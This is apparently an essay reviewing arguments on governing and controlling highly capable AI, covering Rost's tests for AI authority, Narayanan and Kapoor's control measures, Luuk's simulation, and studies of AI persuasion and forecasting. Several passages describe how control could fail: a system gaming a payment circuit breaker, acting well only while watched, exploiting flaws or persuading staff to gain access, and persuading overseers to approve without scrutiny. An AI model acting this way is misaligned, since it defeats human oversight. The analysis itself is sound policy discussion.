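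People who focus on a target can also miss what it leaves out. Farrell and colleagues argue that central banks before 2008 reduced the financial economy to a few key variables, so it looked stable while trouble built up in the housing market. They say this brought on the financial crisis, though Rost also mentions fragmented national supervision and banks with too little capital. Legislators who judged central banks by inflation alone would have had little reason to intervene. Reform afterwards was modest, and Rost notes that the Financial Stability Board, the international body that watches for such risks, still cannot enforce its recommendations.

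Companies and central banks are more capable than any individual, and people govern them mostly through other organisations. A tax authority with thousands of staff can audit a multinational, which no citizen could do alone, because the authority and the company are roughly matched. Farrell and colleagues stress that it took long and deliberate effort to build the institutions that tempered earlier technologies, such as libel law for print and deposit insurance for banking.

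### Are corporations really superintelligences?

Yudkowsky accepts that corporations beat individuals at work that splits into many parts, but he denies that this makes them superintelligent. An example on Arbital is a company the size of Microsoft playing Go in 2010. The company could have let its strongest player choose the moves, but it would not have played much better than that player, so it would have lost to the world champion. Yudkowsky thinks that corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and that companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee.

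His main evidence is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov played against thousands of people who discussed their moves in an online forum and then voted, with four strong players advising them. Kasparov won, which MIRI attributes to how slowly people exchange ideas by talking. Voting probably hurt too, since it selects the most popular move, and in a difficult position only a few players may see the best one. But the group held out for 62 moves, and a single game is weak evidence of how well a group could do with a better method of combining its members' ideas.

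AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* reaches a similar conclusion using philosopher Nick Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence: speed, collective and quality. Corporations come closest to the collective kind, although Bostrom reserved that term for something much more powerful than any existing group. They fall short on speed, because no number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute, and on quality, which means better thinking rather than more of it. The article suggests that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to come up with Einstein's theory of general relativity. That can't be tested, but it illustrates why adding people may not help with a problem that one person has to grasp as a whole.

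Yudkowsky argued against Chollet that a single system can overtake a whole civilisation's work. People had studied Go for centuries, and AlphaGo Zero surpassed them in three days. But AI research often can't be practised as quickly as Go, because researchers must wait for experiments to finish. Yudkowsky allowed for this delay, guessing that making AI researchers think a thousand times faster might speed up progress only fifty times, which would still be an enormous change.

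Superhuman collectives have existed for a long time, but superintelligence would be new. This difference matters most when people use corporations to draw conclusions about controlling AI. In *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, a video by the science communicator Robert Miles, some people who accept the comparison conclude that corporations need much tighter control, while others point to the wealth that corporations have helped create. Yudkowsky thinks neither side can learn much about superintelligent AI from corporations. A corporation faces rivals and governments whose people think as fast as its own and at least as well. An AI that thought much faster, and could run perfectly cooperative copies of itself, might act before any of them could respond.

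### Rost's six tests for authority

Rost starts from a similar worry and argues that theories of government assume "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. John Rawls required that citizens be able to follow the reasons for the use of political power, and Philip Pettit required that they be able to contest it. Joseph Raz allowed people to obey an authority they don't understand if it helps them act on reasons they already have, but they must still be able to judge its record. Citizens can't meet any of these requirements if the authority's thinking is too far beyond theirs.

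Rost draws on such theories for six tests of any proposal to give an AI authority. He first tries each test on an existing institution, then applies all six to an imaginary superintelligent one.

| Test | What it asks | Existing example | Result for a superintelligent authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | COMPAS, a sentencing tool | Structural failure that needs new theory |
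| Accountability | Must it explain itself, and can anyone punish it? | Central banks | Failure that better technology might fix |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Failure that better technology might fix |
| Non-domination | Can people prevent it from interfering with them arbitrarily? | The European Commission | Structural failure that needs new theory |
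| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels cannot? | National parliaments' "yellow card" in the EU | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Resilience | Can the wider system survive its failure? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Structural failure that better design might fix |

Existing institutions pass some tests but have trouble with others. COMPAS estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, and its developer keeps the method secret. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges could consult it, with warnings about its limits, but could not let it determine a sentence. Roman dictators held full authority for at most six months, and Cincinnatus resigned after sixteen days. Elsewhere, emergency powers have often outlasted the emergency. National parliaments can object that the EU is taking on something they should handle themselves. When twelve did so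 in 2012, the Commission withdrew its proposal, but said the reason was a lack of support from governments in the Council.

Rost's imaginary authority is a single AI that is substantially more capable than any person or institution across a broad range of government matters. It has a limited mandate, such as monitoring compliance with a treaty. People can suspend or dissolve it, and they must renew its mandate periodically. Rost assumes that it is at least trying to do its job.

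He thinks better design could help with two of the four structural failures. First, the mandate would tend to grow, because legislatures would hand more tasks to a body that kept outperforming them, and because everyone would be tempted to let it exceed its powers in a crisis. Independent courts with clear rules might limit that growth. Second, a single AI is a single point of failure, and using several AIs that checked one another might reduce the danger.

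Rost thinks institutional design alone cannot repair the failures of legitimacy and non-domination. Publishing the AI's reasoning would not help if citizens could not follow it. On Pettit's account, one party dominates another by having an uncontrolled capacity to interfere, even if it never interferes. The usual remedy is to change the institution, but here the domination comes from the difference in capability. Someone who thinks only actual interference makes people less free would not count such unused power as a failure.

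Rost also finds that safeguards that work separately today would start to fail together, because legitimacy, accountability and non-domination all depend on people's ability to evaluate the AI. For example, if three checks each miss a problem 20% of the time, all three will miss it less than 1% of the time if they are independent, but 20% of the time if they always fail together.

Critics could say that a superintelligent ruler was bound to fail tests taken from democratic theory. Rost answers that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests. But he calls a difference in capability "radical" when the overseers can no longer judge the agent well enough to keep the usual checks working. It is therefore partly true by definition that these checks fail when the difference is radical. It remains open whether an AI would create such a difference, and in which fields. People can see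 who won a game of Go even though they can't follow all of KataGo's judgements. Rost himself suggests confining a radically more capable AI to areas where people can judge it by results.

Rost's conclusions also concern AI with governing authority, which a system that designs drugs or writes software doesn't need. He thinks some of the same problems will arise with AI advisers well before anyone proposes an AI ruler, because officials may lose the ability to judge the advice. A legislature could refuse to give AI binding authority without limiting its capability, which would avoid both of the failures that Rost thinks design can't fix. That would work only as long as officials could still tell when to reject the AI's advice. In Good's 1970 scenario, the machine took power by giving advice that people kept following.

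## The "normal technology" argument: limit power, not capability

A legislature that refuses to give an AI binding authority limits the AI's power but not its capability. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for treating almost all AI this way. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to transform the economy too, though over decades.

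### From capability to power to harm

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that biology does not fix human ability. People today differ little in body and brain from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is another such tool, so the relevant comparison is between an AI and people using AI. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which the AI is more intelligent than those people.

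A person with an AI can, almost by definition, do at least as well as the AI alone. Someone with a chess engine, for example, can always play the engine's move. But this is true however little the person contributes, and in chess the person now contributes almost nothing. The comparison is reassuring only if the person can still tell when the machine is wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor then turn from intelligence to power. They describe the fear of losing control of AI as having two causal steps: more capable systems gain more power, and powerful systems then act against people's interests. They accept that capability will probably keep increasing indefinitely, so people can intervene only by stopping capability from turning into power or by trying to ensure that a powerful system does no harm.

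Most people who worry about superintelligence doubt that anyone could keep a sufficiently capable system from gaining power. They therefore work on alignment, which means getting a system to act as its developers or users intend. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people can rely so heavily on alignment, but they think people can keep capable systems from gaining power.

A capability limit would take effect before either step. Narayanan and Kapoor leave it out of this choice because they assume that capability will keep rising. For anyone who thinks governments could hold capability down, such a limit is a third option.

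"AI as Normal Technology" also bases its optimism about control on a forecast. It argues that control is much easier if AI systems are not meaningfully more capable than people with AI assistance, especially if AI does not become superhuman at persuasion, as it predicts. Capability can rise indefinitely without breaking this condition only if the people in charge keep getting more capable along with their tools.

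### The controls they propose

Suppose a company lets an AI system pay its suppliers. Narayanan and Kapoor's controls, many of which come from cybersecurity and safety engineering, might work as follows.

- Under the principle of least privilege, the system gets only the access it needs for the job. It can read invoices and prepare payments, but it can't open the payroll or change its own permissions.
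- Auditors check before launch, and at intervals afterwards, whether it pays the right people the right amounts.
- Monitoring software alerts staff when something unusual happens, such as ten payments in an hour to a new supplier.
- A circuit breaker stops all payments once the day's total passes a set limit. Stock markets gained new circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, when prices collapsed and recovered within minutes.
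- A fail-safe puts the system into a safe state if it malfunctions. Here, that means it pays nobody.
- Payments wait in a queue for a day, so that staff can reverse them.

Narayanan and Kapoor add ideas from AI safety research, such as using language models to judge proposed actions and having simpler, more reliable AI systems oversee more capable ones. They expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of controlling AI, much as factory workers now spend their time watching and adjusting machines.

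None of these controls requires the system to be bad at bookkeeping. But a system that learned where the circuit breaker trips could keep each day's payments just below the limit, as a dishonest clerk might. Companies catch such clerks by varying their checks and by having people who don't depend on the clerk for information look at the accounts, and a fixed list of controls would be much weaker.

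The list does not include human approval of every action. If the company pays 2,000 invoices a day and a careful check takes two minutes, checking them all would take about 67 hours of work a day, which is more than eight people could do in eight-hour shifts. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that the reviewers would end up approving payments without looking, or the company would lose business to a less careful rival. They want people to step in when monitoring finds something that needs a decision.

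Narayanan and Kapoor distrust alignment as the main defence against misuse because a model can lack the context needed to identify a malicious request. An attacker who wants to steal an employee's password might collect personal details from social media, then ask a model for a persuasive email. Neither task is malicious in itself, and the request doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or theft. Giving the model enough information about the user to distinguish the two would violate the principle of least privilege. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work better because they act where the attack takes place. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that alignment makes models less offensive and deters casual attackers.

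"AI as Normal Technology" treats the misuse of an obedient model separately from the risk that a system pursues aims nobody intended. For the second risk, it relies on how organisations adopt technology, arguing that people trust a system with large tasks only after it has proved reliable in small ones. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, for example, and its owners would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory.

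This should screen out systems that take orders too literally, but it may miss one that behaves well in small matters because it is being watched. Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of deception an engineering problem. They point out that developers already test for it, that AI can help detect it, and that overseers can examine a system's internals. They admit that how much such examination helps depends on the system's design and on how much people invest in understanding it.

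### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor base their policy programme on resilience, a society's capacity to take a shock and keep functioning. They want governments to require reports of AI accidents, protect whistleblowers, hire more technical experts and encourage software makers to use AI to find flaws in their own products. They think these measures would help no matter what AI turns out to be.

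They also recommend some measures that would help only if they are right about AI. These include promoting competition, releasing open models that anyone can download, and having several regulators instead of one. They concede that these policies could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they want governments to pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course. That may be difficult with open models, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

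"AI as Normal Technology" rejects nonproliferation, meaning policies that restrict who can have powerful AI, such as export controls, licences and bans on open models. It gives two main reasons. First, the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become increasingly harsh. Second, if everyone depends on a few companies' models, a flaw in one endangers all its users at once, as happened when worms spread through Windows computers in the 2000s.

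A capability limit is a different policy because it would also bind the favoured companies. If nobody were allowed to build the most powerful systems, the worry about depending on a few suppliers of powerful AI would mostly disappear. Enforcement would still be a worry, because somebody would have to inspect data centres around the world, including smaller and smaller ones as training became cheaper.

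Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that there is a natural place to draw the line. In their May 2025 essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, they argue that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. If they are right, a legal limit at "human level" would not mark the point where AI becomes dangerous. A limit could still be useful, just as speed limits are useful without marking the point where driving becomes dangerous, but its supporters would have to justify where they set it.

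### Self-improvement

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor restated their view more simply. AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, so society has many chances to shape the results. Many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, if an AI became twice as good at designing drugs, those drugs would still have to go through clinical trials. They added that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

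Their critics are mostly thinking of recursive self-improvement, the loop that Good expected to cause an intelligence explosion. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which also produced the scenario *AI 2027*, predicts that this loop will start within two to ten years and end with systems so capable that arguments about what AI can't do will no longer matter. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Thompson (2026) contrasts self-improving AI with earlier technologies such as cars, which changed the world but didn't turn themselves into fighter jets. He reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of self-improvement arriving by 2028 at 60%.

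Self-improvement matters much less if the limits are external, but some limits that look external also depend on the system. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the slow progress of self-driving cars to the risk of crashes. The AI Futures Project replies that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, and sometimes in 10 or 20 hours at the wheel. The danger of a crash is external, but how much practice is needed depends on the learner. A system that learned as efficiently as a teenager would need far fewer hours of risky driving, and its development might take months instead of decades.

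In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought researchers were nowhere close to self-improving AI. They acknowledged in a footnote to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if anyone achieves it. This concession fits poorly with the claim that self-improvement cannot overcome the limits that matter. If they were sure of that claim, the arrival of self-improving AI would give them no reason to doubt the thesis.

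Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to their position since. In May 2026 they asked whether AI risks require extraordinary government intervention, and urged people not to skip "the hard work of AI governance". An August 2026 essay offers early evidence, from two case studies, that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

### Luuk's version in numbers

Luuk reaches a similar conclusion from his model of intelligence, knowledge and control. He lists what must happen for a superintelligent AI to cause a catastrophe within minutes to a couple of weeks. Someone must build it, and it must already know enough or learn enough quickly. It must then quickly turn that knowledge into control of something dangerous, be able to cause a catastrophe with that control, and actually do so. Blocking any one of these steps prevents a fast catastrophe, but slower ones remain possible. Narayanan and Kapoor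 would stop AI from turning knowledge into control, while alignment researchers try to stop it from using that control to cause harm.

His formula for the speed advantage of a more intelligent agent over a less intelligent one is

M = (βh + (1 − βh)r)/(βl + (1 − βl)r).

Here βh and βl are the two agents' chances of picking the best hypothesis instead of a random one, and r is the fraction of hypotheses that are productive.

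If βh = 0.9, βl = 0.1 and r = 0.1, the numerator is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91, so the more intelligent agent makes a productive pick 91% of the time. The denominator is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so the less intelligent agent does so 19% of the time. M is therefore 0.91/0.19, or about 4.8. If every hypothesis were productive, M would be 1, because even a random choice would succeed. M approaches 9 as productive hypotheses become rarer, but stays below it.

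In Luuk's simulation, each step that needed outside authorisation took 20 times as long as an ordinary test in the digital setting and five times as long in the physical one. The table gives the average time each agent needed to make all the discoveries it could.

| Setting | Less intelligent agent (β = 0.1) | More intelligent agent (β = 0.9) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, no authorisations | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
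| Digital, with authorisations | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
| Physical, no authorisations | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
| Physical, with authorisations | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

The authorisations shrink the digital advantage so much because they add a similar amount of time for both agents, 56 units for the less intelligent one and 41 for the other. The more intelligent agent's search took only 10.5 units without them, compared with 90 for the less intelligent agent, so its total time grows by a much larger proportion. It still finishes well ahead.

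The same numbers also support limiting intelligence. In the digital setting, requiring authorisations slowed the more intelligent agent by a factor of about five, while using the less intelligent agent without authorisations slowed the search by a factor of 8.6. In the physical setting, the factors were 1.9 and 8.9. This comparison isn't conclusive, because Luuk chose how long the authorisations take, and longer ones would have slowed the agents more. But he concedes that lowering intelligence delays progress substantially in every scenario.

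He gives three replies. First, if an AI is improving itself very fast, nobody can reduce its intelligence in time, and if it is improving slowly, there is also time to control it. Second, a weakened system is less useful, so somebody else will build a stronger one. Third, limiting intelligence doesn't address the danger from an unintelligent agent that has instructions and authority, as history's mediocre autocrats had.

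The first reply works against a plan to weaken a running system, but not against a rule that forbids training it, which is what supporters of a capability limit want. The second is a serious difficulty for any limit that does not bind every developer, though competition also tempts companies to loosen controls. The third is right, and it gives supporters of a capability limit a good reason to want controls too.

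### What the model assumes

Luuk caps intelligence at 1, the level at which an agent always picks the best hypothesis available. In his simulation, such an agent was at most 1.12 times as fast as one at 0.9, so there is almost no room for improvement above "superintelligent". The size of the advantage then depends on the intelligence assigned to the ordinary agent, which Luuk assumes is 0.1 without measuring it in people. When he compared the superintelligent agent with one that chose almost entirely at random, the digital advantage was 77 times without authorisations and 18 times with them.

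The simulation also fixes the time a test takes, however intelligent the agent is. Luuk defends this by saying that a faster testing method would itself have to go through slow tests first. But he admits that better instruments could speed up everything afterwards, and that the simulation leaves this out. This is a large omission, since inventing better methods is one of the main things people expect a superintelligent scientist to do.

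The simulation uses a toy world, which in these settings contains 100 yes-or-no hypotheses that might be productive and 900 that never are. The value of confirming one hypothesis depends on a few others, and an agent can test some of them only after confirming their prerequisites. Each test settles a single hypothesis, and the agent cannot apply what it learned from one to the next. There are no rival agents. Luuk says the simulation illustrates his ideas and is not an empirical model of AI systems in use.

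Luuk's recommendations also differ from Narayanan and Kapoor's in two ways. He wants developers to keep dangerous knowledge out of training data and to limit what models can look up. Narayanan and Kapoor count removing dangerous capabilities from models as nonproliferation, which they think generally leaves society less resilient. Luuk would also have models only give advice by default, and would require explicit approval before they could act on their own. If that meant approving each action separately, it would face the problem of reviewers who stop checking what they approve.

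### Can people keep access and capability apart?

The argument for limiting power assumes that an AI gets access only when somebody grants it. A capable system might instead find a software flaw, steal a password or talk an employee into helping, and security incidents in 2026 made this concern more than hypothetical. Luuk considers an extreme version of the objection, in which every sufficiently complex system contains a flaw that leads to critical authority, and a superintelligent agent will find it. If that were true, he says, control would be futile, leaving only alignment.

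He answers that an agent that finds a flaw also needs the information and access to exploit it, and must act before anyone responds. Whether it can depends on how people built the particular system. Persuading an employee should achieve little if two people must approve each critical action and confirm it through a separate channel. Narayanan and Kapoor add that defenders can use AI too, and can check their own systems for flaws before an attacker does.

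These are good replies to the claim that control must fail, but they do not show that it will succeed. That question has to be answered separately for thousands of individual systems, such as those of banks and power grids, many of which run on old software that nobody has checked very carefully.

Another objection is that people will grant the access because doing so is profitable. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that organisations adopt AI cautiously in sensitive work. A widely used tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Most of the roughly 50 systems they studied that predict people's behaviour still used decades-old statistical methods. The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest adopters set the pace. Its example is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested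 update. The company took it down only briefly, and millions of people went on asking it questions.

The two sides also read the evidence about doctors differently. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* cites an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The surveys asked different questions, so both figures could be right. Neither shows how often doctors follow the advice without checking it, which would be better evidence of how much power AI has gained.

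Narayanan and Kapoor regard races to cut corners on safety as an old problem with a known solution. Steamboat owners and meatpackers neglected safety while the harm fell on other people, and stopped when regulation made them bear the consequences themselves. They also think poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be good business. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They cite social media as a counterexample, where it is hard to prove that a product caused a particular harm and regulators acted slowly.

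"AI as Normal Technology" also excludes military AI from its analysis. The AI Futures Project names the military as one of the three adopters that matter most, along with governments and AI companies. The companies are particularly hard to cover with a policy that focuses on deployment, because they can use a new model for their own research before releasing it, and the rules for hospitals or aircraft do not apply to that work.

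Purely digital work has few natural delays that institutions can use. Luuk agrees that an agent able to move money or reconfigure cloud computers at machine speed could act before any overseer noticed. He proposes to "put physics in the loop", for example by requiring a hardware key, a second person's approval or a waiting period before a critical action.

Companies buy AI largely to avoid such delays, and Luuk concedes that commercial pressure will erode them. A regulator could help by imposing the same waiting period on every bank in a country, as a stock exchange halts trading for every broker. No bank would then lose customers to a domestic rival by being careful. Foreign banks would still have a reason to skip the wait, and so would armed forces that fear a faster enemy.

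## Forecasting and persuasion: two skills in which AI was predicted to stay near human level

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for controlling capable AI depends partly on how capable it becomes, and they made two testable predictions about this. In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predicted that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They do not appear to have replied publicly to the results since then.

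The persuasion prediction matters more for control, because monitoring and approval steps are of little use if the system can persuade the people in charge to approve things without proper scrutiny.

### The supposed ceiling

The predictions rest on what Narayanan and Kapoor call irreducible error, the error that nobody can avoid because the outcome depends partly on chance. No one, however clever, can correctly call more than half of fair coin tosses in the long run. Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasting and persuasion both have a lot of irreducible error and that trained people are already close to the limit. If so, even a far more capable system could do only slightly better than they do.

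Chance limits how accurate forecasts can be, but that doesn't mean people are near the limit. The only direct way to find out is for someone to do better. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that making their predictions precise takes care. They haven't decided how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience in persuasion, and that choice turned out to matter.

### Persuasion by text

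*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The median chat lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved participants, compared with the control group, and how many points further the AI moved them.

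| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions, chose the topics, and averaged eight hours of paid research before competing for prizes of up to £1,000. Then 43 of them came back for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They trailed the AI in the same experiment by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after it, although their own improvement was small enough to be chance. No individual debater or member of the public did better than the AI's average.

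The AI seems to have won by writing more and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The total number of claims predicted a group's persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

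This is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider human slowness irrelevant in most areas, because slowness appears to have been people's main limitation in text conversations. They could call it one of the minor weaknesses their prediction should allow for, but anyone who uses an AI to persuade people also gets its speed.

The same result suggests that a messaging platform might remove much of the AI's advantage by capping the length and speed of AI messages, without making the model any less capable. The caps would work only where the platform could tell which accounts were AI.

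The effects had also faded when the researchers followed up five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers. A friend or a doctor might do better than a debater, and people might be more persuasive face to face.

### Is giving to charity against your own interest?

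The first three experiments don't test the prediction about self-interest, because participants gave up nothing by changing their minds about a policy. The fourth involved real money, though not much. After the conversation, each of 2,888 participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. They increased donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with the control conversation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

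Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out a limit of this kind of test when they discussed an earlier study in which people could give up a £20 bonus to charity. People often donate voluntarily, so such tests don't necessarily show whether AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous.

I think that is right, and a donation of part of a £1 bonus should not count — 

or at least not for much — as acting against one's own interest. The donor is slightly poorer, but she may care about the children more than about 50 pence, and in that case the persuader helped her do something she values. A clear case would be one in which people do something they had good reason to refuse and would regret once they understood it, such as giving a fraudster their savings.

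The persuasion prediction is untested as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it, but the fundraising result weakens the argument behind it. If trained people were already near the limit of persuasion, an AI should not have been able to raise three times as much as professional fundraisers. Perhaps people are near the limit only when the request goes against the listener's self-interest, but that would need its own evidence.

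A company could test this prediction with staff who had agreed to take part in security drills. Trained human testers and an AI would each try to talk them into revealing a password or approving a false payment. The AI would work at its normal speed, as it would for a real attacker. If the AI succeeded much more often than the best team of testers, the prediction would be wrong. If large trials found little difference, the prediction would have passed a serious test.

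### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability someone gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. For a forecast of 80%, the score is

- (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens
- (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't.

This score includes irreducible error. Suppose events of some kind happen 80% of the time and nobody can tell in advance which ones will. A perfect forecaster says 80% every time and averages 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. A slightly worse forecaster who always says 70% averages 0.17. Nearly all of the second forecaster's error is unavoidable, so a superintelligence could improve on that score by only 0.01.

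But how much error is unavoidable depends on what a forecaster can find out. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a Telling the Future blog post by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes how Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question. Few human forecasters would have done that, so what looked like chance to them may have been predictable from sources they hadn't read.

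### AI against superforecasters

ForecastBench is a running test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records at forecasting. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best language model and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For the top system, built by Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41, so a gap like the one observed would often arise by chance between equally good forecasters. This result is compatible with a tie or a small lead for either side.

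The comparison is weaker than it sounds. The Institute last collected predictions from superforecasters in 2024, so the superforecasters and the latest AI systems have answered entirely different questions. The Institute adjusts their scores for the difficulty of the questions, but it acknowledges that this adjustment gets less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

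Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is a good one. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was particularly about teams, and ForecastBench doesn't test AI against a team.

Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where traders bet on events and the price is the crowd's combined forecast. An AI can do well on these questions by copying the price. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that, as of 11 August 2026, none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the market price it was working from. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median forecast came closest. Nobody has shown that AI beats the crowd on these questions.

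### AI against a human team

The forecasting platform Metaculus has run a better test of the prediction, because both sides answer the same questions at about the same time. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a contest in early 2026 between ten of its professional forecasters, or Pros, and the ten bots that had done best on a separate set of questions. Metaculus combined each side's forecasts into one. The Pros could see and discuss one another's forecasts.

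When an event happens, the bots' score for that question is

100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability),

so zero is a tie and a negative score means the Pros did better. Over 99 questions the bots averaged −1.25. That is about what they would get for saying 79% when the Pros said 80%. In the second quarter of 2025 they had averaged −20.03 over 93 questions, which is more like saying 65% against 80%.

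The 95% confidence interval for the 2026 result runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so the contest doesn't show which side was better. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. Individually, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot.

Many of the questions weren't geopolitical, such as those about Tesla's deliveries or the price of petrol. The bots did better on numerical questions than on yes-or-no ones. The Pros were barely ahead of the bots, and they may have had help from AI themselves, since *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a Metaculus review, reports that Pros use language models too.

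### What winning the Metaculus Cup means

On 5 September 2026, an AI for the first time won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

This is impressive, but the Cup is open to anyone, so its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best, and many answer only a few questions. In the spring 2026 Cup, one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd out of 1,130, in the top 3%. It was also 33rd among the 54 entrants who answered more than three quarters of the questions, which is below the middle. A first-place finish can't be explained by other entrants answering few questions, but it still means beating individuals in one season, not a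 team or the crowd's combined forecast.

AI has beaten almost every individual in an open forecasting contest and roughly matched a strong human team, but no test has shown it clearly outperforming such a team. The prediction that AI would stay near human level at forecasting still holds, but by a much smaller margin than in 2025.

An AI that only matches the accuracy of human forecasters can still be more useful than they are. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the startup FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A law that capped AI at the accuracy of the best human forecaster would not change that difference in price and speed.

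### Is there room above the best people?

If the best teams are close to the limit, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, AI should catch up with them and then stop improving much. The real test of their argument is how much AI improves after it catches up.

Scott Alexander's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, cites a 2010 study by Daniel Reeves and others. It found that prediction markets had only 3% less error than simple statistical models on sports and 6% less on films' box office takings, which suggests skill soon stops helping. Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately keep teams evenly matched, which makes their games unusually hard to predict. On Metaculus's mostly geopolitical questions, Pro forecasters improve on simple guessing by about 0.13 Brier points, about three times the improvement that markets managed in sports.

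He puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans at about 70%, but his rough estimates of the ceiling are fairly modest. If human traders give an event a 50% chance and it is going to happen, he thinks the best possible AI would give it between 54% and 62% on average. It is debatable whether that is "meaningfully" better, and Narayanan and Kapoor never set a threshold.

Existing tests also leave out some of the questions that governments care about most. The Cup covers only about the next four months. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how a vaccine mandate would change the number of deaths.

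Settling the forecasting prediction would require a live contest on geopolitical questions between AI and a human team that can discuss and update its forecasts, with a threshold for AI's lead agreed in advance. If scores varied as much as in the Metaculus contest, it would take about 830 questions to distinguish a gap of 1.25 points from chance, but 100 would be enough for a gap of 5. Clear and repeated wins for AI by more than the threshold would refute the prediction. If AI instead stayed level with the best teams for years while improving at other tasks, that would be good evidence that people were already near the limit.

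## General-purpose models in 2025 and 2026: how far superhuman capability has become the default

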